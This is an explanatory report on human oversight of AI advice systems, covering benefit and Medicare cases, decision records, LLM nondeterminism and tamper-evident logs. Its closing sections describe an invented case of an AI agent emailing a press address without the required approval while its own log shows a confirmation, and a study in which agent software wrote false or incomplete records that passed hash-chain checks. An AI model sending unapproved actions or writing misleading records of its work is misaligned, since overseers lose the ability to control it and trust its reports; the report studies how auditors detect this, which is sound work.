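# Human oversight of AI advice: when records make review possible and when logs go unread

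## AI advice, the people who review it and the records it leaves

An AI advice system recommends a decision that a person may accept or reject. It might recommend refusing a claim, flag a payment for closer scrutiny or rank job applicants. The decision-maker is the person who accepts or rejects the recommendation before it takes effect. Later reviewers are the supervisors, auditors, regulators and courts who examine recommendations and decisions afterwards. Both roles exist to catch the system's mistakes.

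Whether anyone notices a problem with AI advice depends partly on records. A reviewer who cannot see what a recommendation was based on can only guess whether it is sound. Someone also has to read the records, and plenty of organisations keep them without doing so.

### Systems that advise and systems that decide

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an advice system for benefit advances, which new Universal Credit claimants can request to cover bills before their first regular payment. According to DWP's public description of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines each one. The model gives the employee little advice, since the employee sees no risk rating and is not told that the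 model selected the case. DWP also mixes in cases from a control group, so a referral alone reveals little about whether the model flagged the case.

The largest current example in insurance is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures under the pilot, and private companies use AI tools to handle the requests. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, reports that a human clinician must review every denial, and that the companies can earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay. How much the clinicians decide is in dispute. According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation for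 non-payment, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, alleges that AI-driven review has produced inappropriately high denial rates.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a medical scenario in which an AI tool examines CT scans of the head for bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then interprets the images and decides what to do, and a senior radiologist audits such decisions.

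A system that decides alone puts its output into effect without passing it to a person first. One process can include both automatic decisions and decisions made by people. DWP approves some advance requests automatically when no fraud control has marked them as high risk, so a person sees only the remainder. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that manages billing for hospitals and doctors, describes a similar process at commercial insurers. She says the AI approves straightforward requests and routes the others to a clinician, so it determines which patients can receive a denial even though it never issues one. A later reviewer who looks only at the cases that people handled will therefore miss every request the system approved alone.

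People can also come to treat advice as a decision out of habit. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it, and experiments have found it even among experienced radiologists. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. One of its examples is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. Frequent agreement does not prove deference, since a very accurate tool would produce it too. Still, the EDPS seems right to advise that where people rely heavily on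 a system's recommendations, the organisation should oversee the system as though it operated on its own.

### Three moments of review

People can review a recommendation before the decision, in routine checks afterwards, or after a complaint or incident. They need different information from the records in each case.

The person who reviews AI advice before a decision is the decision-maker, such as a caseworker, an insurer's clinician or a radiologist. The EDPS considers this the most consequential moment for review, because a person can still stop a harmful output before it takes effect. The decision-maker needs to see the recommendation, the facts it rested on and some indication of how reliable the system is on similar cases. They also need something to check the recommendation against. A radiologist has the scan, but a caseworker may have only the claimant's form and whatever documents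 were attached. The information must also be quick to find. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems.

Supervisors, auditors, safety officers and regulators carry out routine checks afterwards. They mostly look for patterns, so they need records of many cases in a form that allows comparison. For example, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) compares how often the model flagged people in a given group with how often employees then confirmed the flag. The model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but employees rejected the flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. For some age groups, a higher chance of being flagged went with a lower chance that the flag was correct. DWP concluded that the model was not working as effectively as it would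 expect and decided to retrain it.

No employee handling one request at a time could have seen that. The analysis was possible because DWP could link each flag to the later human decision. Too few claimants had answered the equality questions, so age was the only legally protected characteristic that the analysts could examine. The method also counts a referral as correct whenever an employee refused the payment, so the employees' mistakes carry over into the results.

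CMS is responsible for routine checks in the Medicare pilot. According to the National Law Review, it audits the companies' determinations against Medicare's coverage criteria, and inaccurate ones may lead to financial penalties. Early in the pilot, between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned, Hanson recounts.

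A complaint or incident may lead an appeal body, a court, a regulator or an internal investigator to review a single case, perhaps months later. Under the pilot's payment rules, patients and providers keep their existing appeal rights, and CMS does not pay a company for a denial overturned on appeal. UK claimants can also appeal a refused advance through the standard process. But the DWP employee did not know that the model had made the referral, so the employee's notes do not show why this claimant came under scrutiny. Finding out requires records from the system itself.

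This reviewer needs a record of the case as it stood on the day of the decision: the data the system received, the model version that ran, what appeared on the screen and the reasons the decision-maker gave at the time. This material is often hard to assemble. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions while loan officers keep authority over lending. The paper argues that in many real deployments, the history an investigator would want is scattered across experiment-tracking software, build logs, configuration files and email threads. It illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

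The first moment differs from the other two because the reviewer can still change the outcome before it takes effect. How much time has passed doesn't matter. An office that holds its decision letters for a weekly batch check is still reviewing before the decision takes effect. A supervisor who reads the file an hour after the letter has gone out can improve the next decision, but the claimant will need a correction or an appeal to change this one.

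### What counts as a record

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines it as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. In a benefits office, the log might show that the system returned "refuse" for a case at 10:42 and that a particular user pressed "accept" at 10:44. This helps establish the order and timing of the events, but not why either happened.

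A decision record covers one decision and contains the recommendation, its basis, who decided and why. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often keep a record of which rule somebody applied, to which material and with what limits. Without that, someone reading later cannot properly explain or challenge the decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar distinction in more technical terms. An ordinary compliance log records that a decision took place and which system made it, whereas a full decision trace also includes the available data, the model version, the thresholds and any human override.

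Even a good decision record may depend on other documents, and a later reviewer has to be able to follow the links. A reconstructable trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can establish what the system received, what it produced, what the person saw and what the person did. This is similar to an audit trail in computer security, which NIST's *audit trail* entry describes as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from beginning to end. What the person saw should be recorded separately because it can differ from what the system produced. In the DWP case, the model produces a probability of fraud that the employee never sees. An investigator who assumed the employee had seen it would misjudge the employee's decision.

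All of these records concern what happened in particular cases. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) calls them records *from* a system, as distinct from records *about* it. Records from a system show how it worked in practice, including how people used it, what they did through its interface and what results it returned. Records about a system, such as risk assessments, test data, model specifications and staff training manuals, describe how an organisation commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. Broadly, they set out what should happen.

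A reviewer generally needs both logs of what a system did and documentation of how it was designed and tested. If a log shows that the system gave a claim a fraud score of 0.81, the score means little until the reviewer knows what threshold the office had set, what the designers meant the model to predict and how well it did in testing on similar claims. Even good documentation cannot show whether the system behaved as designed on a particular day. DWP's public description of its model is documentation of this kind, but it is incomplete for outsiders. It explains the model's purpose and safeguards, while the department withholds the model version, architecture and datasets under freedom-of-information law.

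Chappidi and colleagues also point out that software can capture some records automatically, while others need a person to type something in. A system can store the time of a click without effort from anyone, but the decision-maker has to take the time to write down why they clicked. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call the overall aim "reviewability", which means keeping the technical and organisational records people need to assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole.

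### Approving a case and overseeing a system

Some people must approve every case, while others watch a system run and step in when something looks wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the approver to a gate and the monitor to a switch. The usual terms are "human in the loop" for the approver and "human on the loop" for the monitor, but people use them so loosely that they cause considerable confusion. The easiest way to tell the roles apart is to check whether decisions still go out when the person is away, as they do with a monitor but not with an approver.

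Requiring a person to approve every case guarantees only that somebody clicked, so it is not necessarily a stronger safeguard than having someone monitor the system and intervene when needed. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. An attentive monitor who intervenes in one case in a hundred might meet that definition, but a person who presses "approve" on each case without judging it does not.

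Baum and Laux argue that oversight always belongs to the switch role, because an approver is part of the process and would be checking their own work by overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues are less strict and count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as performing oversight in real time. The two positions are similar in practice, since both allow one person to hold both roles and recommend further layers of review by other people.

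An approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. An organisation can appoint a reviewer and still withhold any of these. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers could formally override it. The EDPS describes heavy workloads, insufficient training and, in some offices, local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debt notices by automated data-matching, staff had the theoretical power to stop a wrong notice but little incentive to do so, because performance targets rewarded volume. Many processed notices without proper review.

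Willing, expert reviewers can also struggle if they have to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. The time limit explains some of the frustration. The workshops were a design exercise and did not measure how many errors participants caught.

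### An invented benefits office

The same arithmetic applies to offices that handle claims. In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI advice system recommends granting or refusing each claim, and a caseworker must accept or reject every recommendation. All the office's figures are assumed, and none comes from DWP or any other real organisation.

| Feature of the office | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
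| Recommendations per day | 2,000 |
| Share of recommendations that are wrong | 1% (20 per day) |
| Caseworkers, who act as decision-makers | 20, with seven working hours each |
| Time available per case | 4.2 minutes |
| Time needed to reconstruct a case from its records | 25 minutes |
| Chance that reconstruction reveals a wrong recommendation | 60% |
| Auditors, who check cases afterwards | 2 |

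Caseworkers have an average of 4.2 minutes per case because 20 people working seven hours have 8,400 minutes to spread over 2,000 cases. Reconstructing a case means going back through the records to establish what the recommendation was based on. This takes 25 minutes, about six times as long as a caseworker has. Reconstructing every case would take 50,000 minutes a day, the work of 119 caseworkers, and would reveal on average 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations. If the 20 caseworkers did nothing else, they could reconstruct 336 cases a day. The two auditors, working the same hours, could together reconstruct about 33, less than 2% of the system's recommendations.

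## What a record must contain for a recommendation to be reconstructed

The hypothetical benefits office needs 25 minutes to reconstruct a case, assuming the right records exist. A single benefits claim illustrates what those records must contain.

In early March, a claimant applies for housing support. The office refuses anyone whose regular income, averaged over three months, exceeds £1,800 a month. Its AI advice system has two parts: a model that sorts each payment in the employer's payroll report into regular or one-off income, and a fixed rule that averages the regular payments. The claimant earned £1,610 in each of the three months and also received £900 of back pay in February. The employer reported the £900 as "salary", so the model treats it as regular. The average comes to £1,910 and the system recommends refusal. A caseworker accepts the recommendation two minutes later.

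On 20 March the employer corrects the label on the £900 to "arrears". On 1 April the income limit rises to £1,950, and the supplier installs a new version of the model. The claimant appeals in June.

### One recommendation, field by field

| Field | What the record holds for this claim | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Four payments, including £900 with the label "salary" | Did the system receive wrong facts, or mishandle correct ones? |
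| Data sources | The employer's payroll report of 1 March | Who supplied the wrong label, and who can correct it? |
| Model and rule versions | Model 4.2, income limit of £1,800 | Which other claims might have the same fault? |
| Settings | Average over three months | Did the refusal depend on a choice the office had made? |
| Output | "Refuse", average income £1,910 | Did the caseworker follow the system or overrule it? |
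| Screen | "Refuse: income above limit", with the payments behind a link | Could the caseworker have noticed the £900? |
| Pages opened | Summary page only | Did the caseworker look for the payments? |
| Decision | Refusal at 10:44 by a named caseworker | Who was responsible, and when did the refusal take effect? |
| Reason | "Income over limit" | What persuaded the caseworker? |

The record must contain a copy of what the payroll database returned in March. A link to the database takes less space, but in June it leads to a payment labelled "arrears". An appeal officer who follows it will conclude that the model counted obvious back pay as salary, and will blame the model for the employer's mistake. If the record also lacks the rule version, the officer will compare £1,910 with the new limit of £1,950 and find no ground for refusal.

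Settings are easy to overlook because they are part of neither the claimant's data nor the model. If the claimant had also earned £1,610 in each of the three months before these, the six-month average would have been £1,760. That is under the old limit, so the system would have recommended granting the claim if it had averaged over six months. The refusal was therefore partly a result of the length of the averaging period, which somebody in the office chose.

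The fields about the caseworker have to describe what the caseworker did on the day. The office's manual may instruct staff to open the payment list before every refusal, but this caseworker opened only the summary. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* treats such records as essential, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedure. The office can store the version of the page layout and the values that filled it, then rebuild the page on request, instead of photographing every screen. A record of pages opened does not show whether the caseworker read them.

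The reason in this record is almost useless because "income over limit" only repeats the system's output. Writing "February includes an extra £900, which the employer lists as salary" would have taken the caseworker a few seconds more and shown the appeal officer that the caseworker had noticed the payment and relied on the employer's label.

### Four degrees of reconstruction

If the record contains only the system's output and the caseworker's decision, a later reviewer can see what the system recommended and whether the caseworker agreed. That is enough to count how often caseworkers override the system, but not to explain the recommendation or the decision on this claim.

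If the record also includes the screen the caseworker saw and the pages they opened, a reviewer can judge the caseworker. Here the reviewer learns that the £900 was one click away, in a list the caseworker did not open. The office could address the first fact by moving the payments onto the summary page, or the second by training staff to open the list.

Replay means running the same system version on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same output. It requires the inputs, versions and settings, and a working copy of model 4.2, which the supplier may have retired in April. If the replay produces £1,910 and "refuse", the recorded inputs are enough to account for the advice. A different result means the record is incomplete or the system's output varies from run to run. A matching result does not show that the advice was right, because a replay also reproduces the system's mistakes.

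A reviewer who can replay the system can also change an input and see whether the advice changes. Changing "salary" to "arrears" and leaving the rest alone would show whether the employer's label caused the refusal. This is the most useful test for the claimant because it identifies the fact that mattered. It can mislead when inputs work in combination. For example, a model might respond to the label only for payments above a certain size, so a reviewer who tested only a £200 payment would wrongly conclude that labels are irrelevant.

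A reviewer could check much of this claim with a calculator, because the average and the comparison with the limit are simple arithmetic. Only the sorting of payments needs the model.

### What language models add

If the office replaces its system with a language model that reads the whole claim file and drafts a recommendation with reasons, a calculator is no longer much help in reconstructing the recommendation. The record must also contain more inputs.

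The model now receives a prompt, which combines standing instructions with the details of the claim. The office or the supplier may revise those instructions every few weeks, so the record needs the full text as the model received it. Many such systems also search a guidance manual and add the passages they find to the prompt. The record should include the passages themselves, because a title and page number will point to different text after the next revision. The model may also call other software, for instance to look up the claimant's payroll data. Repeating that call in June would return "arrears", so a faithful replay has to give the model the stored reply from March.

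Versions are harder to identify too. A provider can replace a model without changing the product name, and the office may not notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that even identical, openly available models have performed differently depending on which company ran them, and attributes this to differences in prompt templates, numerical compression and serving software. The office should therefore record the provider and the most exact version identifier it can get. If the provider offers no fixed version, the office can at least run the same few test claims every day and note when the answers change.

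### Why identical runs give different answers

Even with a complete record, a replay can produce different text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same text.

Sending a model the same request again often doesn't reproduce its original answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment in which a large open model was asked 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

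The variation begins with rounding. Computers hold these numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. The lab gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper line, rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to the huge number. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition depends on how the chip divides the work. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the chip divides the work differently depending on the batch's size. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A claimant's recommendation can therefore depend, very slightly, on how busy the server was.

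Most of these differences don't change the text. *BlockLock* (2026) explains that they matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, because a tiny shift can then reverse their order. Each token influences the ones after it, so a single reversal can change the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small model one at a time, then repeated them under shared load. The two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens before they diverged, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After diverging, most pairs had almost no further stretches of matching text.

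Besides batch size, the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier calculations can also alter results, so controlling the arithmetic alone is not enough, according to *Vosti* (2026). *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier findings that answers differ between types of chip and between ways of splitting a model over several chips. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if the model, software and device all stay fixed, a checker can rerun the model and look for an exact match. But real services often mix software and chips, and the provider may have changed both by the time of an appeal.

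None of this work measured how often a recommendation flips from refusal to approval. Much of the variation probably matters as little as the difference between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which are both correct answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* sent thousands of requests with fixed random seeds to OpenAI's commercial service and found divergences at only a small number of token positions. Borderline claims are more worrying, because the model may be close to a tie between approval and refusal, and these claims are likely to be among those appealed.

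A reviewer who cannot get an exact replay can run the recorded inputs many times instead. If 97 of 100 runs produce a recommendation to refuse, the original advice was typical of the system. If only 55 do, the claimant came close to receiving the opposite recommendation, which a single replay would not reveal. The reviewer can test a changed input the same way, by comparing the share of refusals when the £900 is labelled "salary" with the share when it is labelled "arrears".

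### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the chip add numbers in the same order every time. With that change, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The change also slows the model, because the quickest way to divide the work depends on batch size. In a timing test by Thinking Machines Lab, a small model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

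Later that month, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% after LMSYS built the method into SGLang, a popular program for running language models. LMSYS still recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *CoRun* (2026) found that the method could cut a server's text output by up to 74%.

Under this approach, one user who needs a repeatable answer slows down everyone in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests, and 415 when one of the 11 had to be repeatable. Their alternative generates text the fast way, then rechecks it in fixed-size chunks and rewrites whatever doesn't match. It does this only for the requests that need it, and speed in the same test recovered to 911 tokens a second. *BlockLock* keeps selected requests repeatable by holding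 the shape of their batch constant. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes every request repeatable at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. The developers tested their own systems, on different models and with different measures of speed, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they do suggest that lost speed is becoming a weaker excuse for not making answers repeatable.

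Even at the slow rate, the invented office would need little computing time. If each of its 2,000 daily recommendations ran to 500 tokens, generating them all would take about 40 minutes at 415 tokens a second, compared with 18 minutes at the ordinary rate. A larger model would take longer.

Timing is a bigger obstacle than speed. The office has to request repeatable output in March, when the system makes the recommendation, because a repeatable run in June may not match an answer the server produced under ordinary load. Nobody knows in March which claimants will appeal, so the office would have to request repeatable output for every claim. An office that rents its model can do this only if the provider offers the option.

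### Records from before and after the decision

Even an exact replay would not show why the office averages income over three months, or whether anyone tested the model on back pay. That information is in records made long before the claim. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* sets out a framework of four stages, each with its own steps and records.

| Stage | Steps | A record that would help with the £900 claim |
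|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The contract term that obliges the supplier to keep model 4.2 available |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Test results for claims that include back pay |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The nine fields above and the refusal letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Findings from earlier checks on refusals |

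The nine fields belong almost entirely to "use", one of twelve steps. Procurement can also determine whether the officer handling a single appeal gets any answers. The paper mentions an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and protected it as intellectual property.

The framework borrows from English administrative law, under which courts generally examine whether a public body reached its decision properly rather than whether they would have made the same decision. A reviewer can do much of that work without understanding how a model works internally. For the £900 claim, the reviewer would ask which kinds of income the designers told the model to consider, what data they trained it on, what information it received in March and how the caseworker used the result.

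*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* applies four tests to information rather than recommending that everything be kept. The information should be relevant to the people who will ask for an account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate to the detail they need, and comprehensible to them. The same record can pass for one reader and fail for another. An appeal officer needs the label on the £900, whereas an auditor deciding whether to keep model 4.2 needs its error rate across thousands of payments.

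Too much information also hides things. The paper draws on earlier research into a "transparency paradox", in which greater visibility leaves people less able to see what matters. An organisation can give a reviewer too much material deliberately, or accidentally because nobody considered what the reviewer needed. This could easily happen with a language model, since the full record of one claim might include a long prompt, a dozen passages of guidance and several database replies, with the word "salary" somewhere in the middle. Recording everything also creates a store of personal information about claimants that others may misuse or leak.

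The paper bases these arguments on legal principle and does not test the framework with working reviewers. It also leaves the format of the records to later work.

### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes proposes a format for the record of a single decision, so that a reader does not have to gather material from every stage. Under this proposal, a sufficient record contains nothing false. Somebody who reads it together with its cited items, and nothing else, can also explain the decision, limit what others may rely on it for, re-derive it and challenge it. Whether the contents are true is a separate problem from whether they are complete. A record can meet the re-derivation requirement by explaining why nobody can repeat the decision.

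Ten questions follow from these uses. Brandes defends each one by asking which use the reader would lose if the record answered only the other nine. The answers below are for the £900 claim.

| Question | Uses that need it | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who was it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The claimant, that they qualify for housing support |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | The £900 might or might not be regular income |
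| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Four payments in the payroll report |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The caseworker, on the system's advice |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | A limit of £1,800, against a three-month average |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | Refusal, for this application only |
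| What does the status not establish? | Bound | That the claimant misstated their income |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The employer's label is correct |
| Can anyone re-derive it, and which parts can they not repeat? | Re-derive | The sum, yes; the sorting, only with model 4.2; the caseworker's judgement, no |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | At the appeals office, if a payment was one-off |

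The nine fields cover the material, the decision-maker, the rule and the outcome, but not what the refusal depended on. If the record had included the fact that the refusal held only while the £900 counted as salary, the employer's correction on 20 March could have prompted the office to reopen the claim, and the claimant might not have needed to appeal.

Brandes also tested how much of this can be checked by software. The test used 164 defective copies, each with one fault, of three invented records about a label in a dataset, the release of a photograph and a change in a clinical-trial registry. A standard format check, which confirms that the required fields are present and of the right type, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required field. It accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, lacked details specific to their subject or contradicted themselves. Three further checks caught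 all 113. But the same person designed the checks and the faults, so the result follows from the design and doesn't show what share of faults the checks would catch in real records.

Two other findings do not depend on the mix of faults. The format check accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were blank. The five example records that came with the format also passed every check, although their instructions for challenging a decision were identical whether the subject was a dataset label or a piece of software. A program that checks one record at a time cannot detect this repetition, which a reader comparing the records would notice at once.

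Another invented record documented a wrong decision, although it contained no false statements and passed every check. A system had flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule for changes made after enrolment began, but this change was made before the study started. Anyone who applies the stated rule to the listed dates can find the error without running the system. Brandes, an independent researcher, did not test the records on readers, so it is unknown whether people would do this in practice.

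The only real records in the work come from a public database under the EU's Digital Services Act, where online platforms file their reasons for restricting content or accounts. The database's format has no field for four of the ten answers: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it and how to challenge it. Platforms could supply these in free text, so Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, 23 of them from one day in November 2026.

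All 25 statements showed who had decided and what restriction resulted. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One of the better statements named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use. Another platform typed "VIDE", French for "empty", into the compulsory field for the facts. Only two statements included anything about the four answers that the format leaves out, and none included information on how to challenge the decision.

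A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. A stricter reading of what qualifies as an explanation, adopted after the first 13 statements, raises the count from 18 to 24. The sample is too small to give a rate for a database of more than 4.7 billion entries. The public database has no field for the route of challenge, so its absence there does not show that platforms withheld it from users. The Act requires platforms to include it in the statement they send to the affected user, but Brandes did not examine those statements.

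## When the record is incomplete or false

A decision record can have every field filled in and still be wrong. Brandes showed this with an invented record about a label in a dataset. In the true version, a piece of software and one of three human annotators disagreed with the label. Brandes rewrote both as agreeing and described the decision as unanimous. The false version passed every automatic check and gave a human reader no reason to suspect it. Someone could have found the lie only by comparing the false version with another record, such as the annotation platform's log.

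One of the real statements in the EU database contained an admitted falsehood. The platform's staff did not know the date of the content they had restricted, so they entered the date of the decision instead to get the statement uploaded.

### Integrity, completeness and fidelity

A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were recorded. It is complete if it includes everything it is supposed to cover. It has fidelity if its entries describe what happened.

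In the hypothetical benefits office, the log for the £900 claim shows that the caseworker opened only the summary page. If a manager edits the log in June to show that the caseworker also opened the payment list, the log loses its integrity. If the software fails to log pages that staff open on a tablet, the log is incomplete, although nobody has tampered with it. If the caseworker types "payments checked" without checking them, that entry lacks fidelity, even if the log is complete and unedited.

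Each fault in a record needs its own remedy. For example, if an office locks its log against editing, a false entry such as "payments checked" will also be preserved, perhaps for years.

### How a hash chain detects alteration

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change should give a different one. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on everything earlier in the log.

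A toy version needs only arithmetic. Suppose the log of the £900 claim consists of three numbers: the average income of 1910, the time of the recommendation (1042) and the time of the caseworker's acceptance (1044). The rule for each hash is:

new hash = remainder when (10 × previous hash + entry) is divided by 97

The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash counts as zero. In June, someone changes the average from £1,910 to £1,970, which makes the refusal look correct under both the old limit and the new one of £1,950.

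| Entry | Hash in March | Hash if the average becomes 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, 1910 | 67 | 30 |
| Recommendation, 1042 | 63 | 81 |
| Acceptance, 1044 | 25 | 11 |

A checker who recalculates the first hash gets 30, but the log still contains 67. If the forger replaces 67 with 30, the second hash no longer fits, because it should now be 81. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from that point on.

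Anyone who controls the whole log can do that. The office should therefore regularly send its latest hash to an outside party as a checkpoint. If an external auditor received 25 in March, a log that ends in 11 cannot be the original. Real systems use much longer hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry that produces the same hash. It is easy with the toy rule, where £1,910 and £2,007 both give 67.

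A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. Suppose the system first recommended granting the claim, at 10:41, and a fault kept that result out of the log. The program calculates the chain from the three entries it has and gets 67, 63 and 25, as it would if the earlier recommendation had never existed. Deleting a logged entry would break the chain or, for the most recent entry, conflict with a checkpoint, but the missing recommendation never had a hash, so its absence does neither. The chain also can't reveal an entry that was false when it was logged, because the program hashes it like any other.

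Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or sending messages. The software that operates an agent usually writes the record of what the agent did. The researchers added a hash chain to one such program and made the program write false records in 28 runs. Half of the records left something out and half included something invented, and all 28 passed the chain's check as valid.

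Records can also lose material when no one interferes with them. A widely used program, run exactly as released, left some of the model's requests out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, and those records looked orderly.

Even careful readers often miss alterations to a record. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and showed them to human readers, whose majority verdict was "altered" for 37% of these records and 10% of the untouched originals. The researchers had chosen alterations that were hard to spot, so readers might catch clumsier ones more often. Comparing the agent's record with a log kept by separate software worked far better. In one set of runs, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

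### When a claim about approval can be checked

Organisations that use AI often say that a person approves everything important. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, such a claim can be checked only if it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The organisation has to fix all of this before the check begins, which prevents it from adjusting the claim to suit the evidence.

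The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that any action covered by the claim broke the policy. It is "supported" only if there is evidence that the records captured every such action and all of them complied. Otherwise the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. For example, a thousand compliant emails are not enough to support a claim if others may have gone unrecorded.

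Zhao constructs a case in which a firm has an AI agent that summarises files and emails documents, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". The narrower, checkable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment beforehand. An authorisation server, separate from the agent, records each approval as a "grant", and the mail gateway that every external email passes through keeps its own log of deliveries. The narrower claim does not cover emails without attachments, so even a verdict of "supported" would leave part of the firm's original statement unchecked.

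| Evidence available | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent sent |
| Agent, server and gateway logs that match for one email | This email complied | The other emails still need checking |
| A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window, a delivery to a press address, and no grant in a complete server log | Claim contradicted | The click was not the approval that the policy requires |
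| No grant for an email, but the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | A grant may have existed |
| A signed, hash-chained agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email | Someone else may have used the agent's account |

The agent's log contains a confirmation of the press email under a user's name, which would fool a casual reviewer. But the agent's own software wrote that entry, and the server has no matching grant. If the server's log had a gap at the relevant time, the missing grant would prove nothing, as with the email from the lost hour.

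Treating a lost log as "undecidable" is logically right, but it means that a firm that loses the evidence of a violation gets a milder verdict than one that keeps it. Unless the loss itself has consequences, the firm has little reason to prevent the next one. Zhao proposes that auditors report the loss as a separate fault, and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence.

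### Why a second record is necessary

Auditors of company accounts have long traced payments from outside sources back into a firm's books. Agents make this harder because an agent's own log is often the only record of what it did. Zhao therefore adds three conditions for a "supported" verdict. Independent evidence must cover every action. Each approval must be tied to the details of the action, such as the recipient and the attachment. The auditor must also check completeness separately from integrity, because a valid hash chain establishes only integrity.

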